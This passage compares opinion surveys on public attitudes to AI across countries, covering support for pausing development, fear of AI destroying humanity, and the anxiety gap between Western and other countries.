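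In the survey, only Britain had a majority in favor of a pause, at 50.8%. Digi24 wrongly reports that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted one. It also describes panic spreading from Silicon Valley to the rest of the West, which a single survey can't show.

Americans stand out more for how strongly they fear AI than for wanting a pause. In the US, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries, which implies about 11% for the other five. In a separate nine-country survey covered by Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. Men were more positive than women in every country.

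In the widest comparison, Gallup and Microsoft surveyed people in 37 countries. The Insider reports that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Anxiety was also high in the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. Gallup calls this the paradox of the anxious West, and its senior researcher Pablo Diego-Rosell says nobody can explain it yet.

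The news site 404 Media suggests that Americans are gloomier about AI partly because AI enthusiasts and company employees keep telling them it could destroy all life. This explanation fits the high anxiety in Canada, Britain, Ireland and New Zealand, where people can follow the same English-language warnings, but it fits Egypt and Palestine less well. Other differences between rich and poor countries could also matter, such as how many people have office jobs that AI might take.

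Across the 37 countries, people who used AI more often tended to trust it more and to be more optimistic about its future. But Just Capital found that 78% of the Americans who used AI most supported pausing or slowing its development, compared with 72% of Americans overall. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day may be happy with it and in no hurry for a more powerful one.
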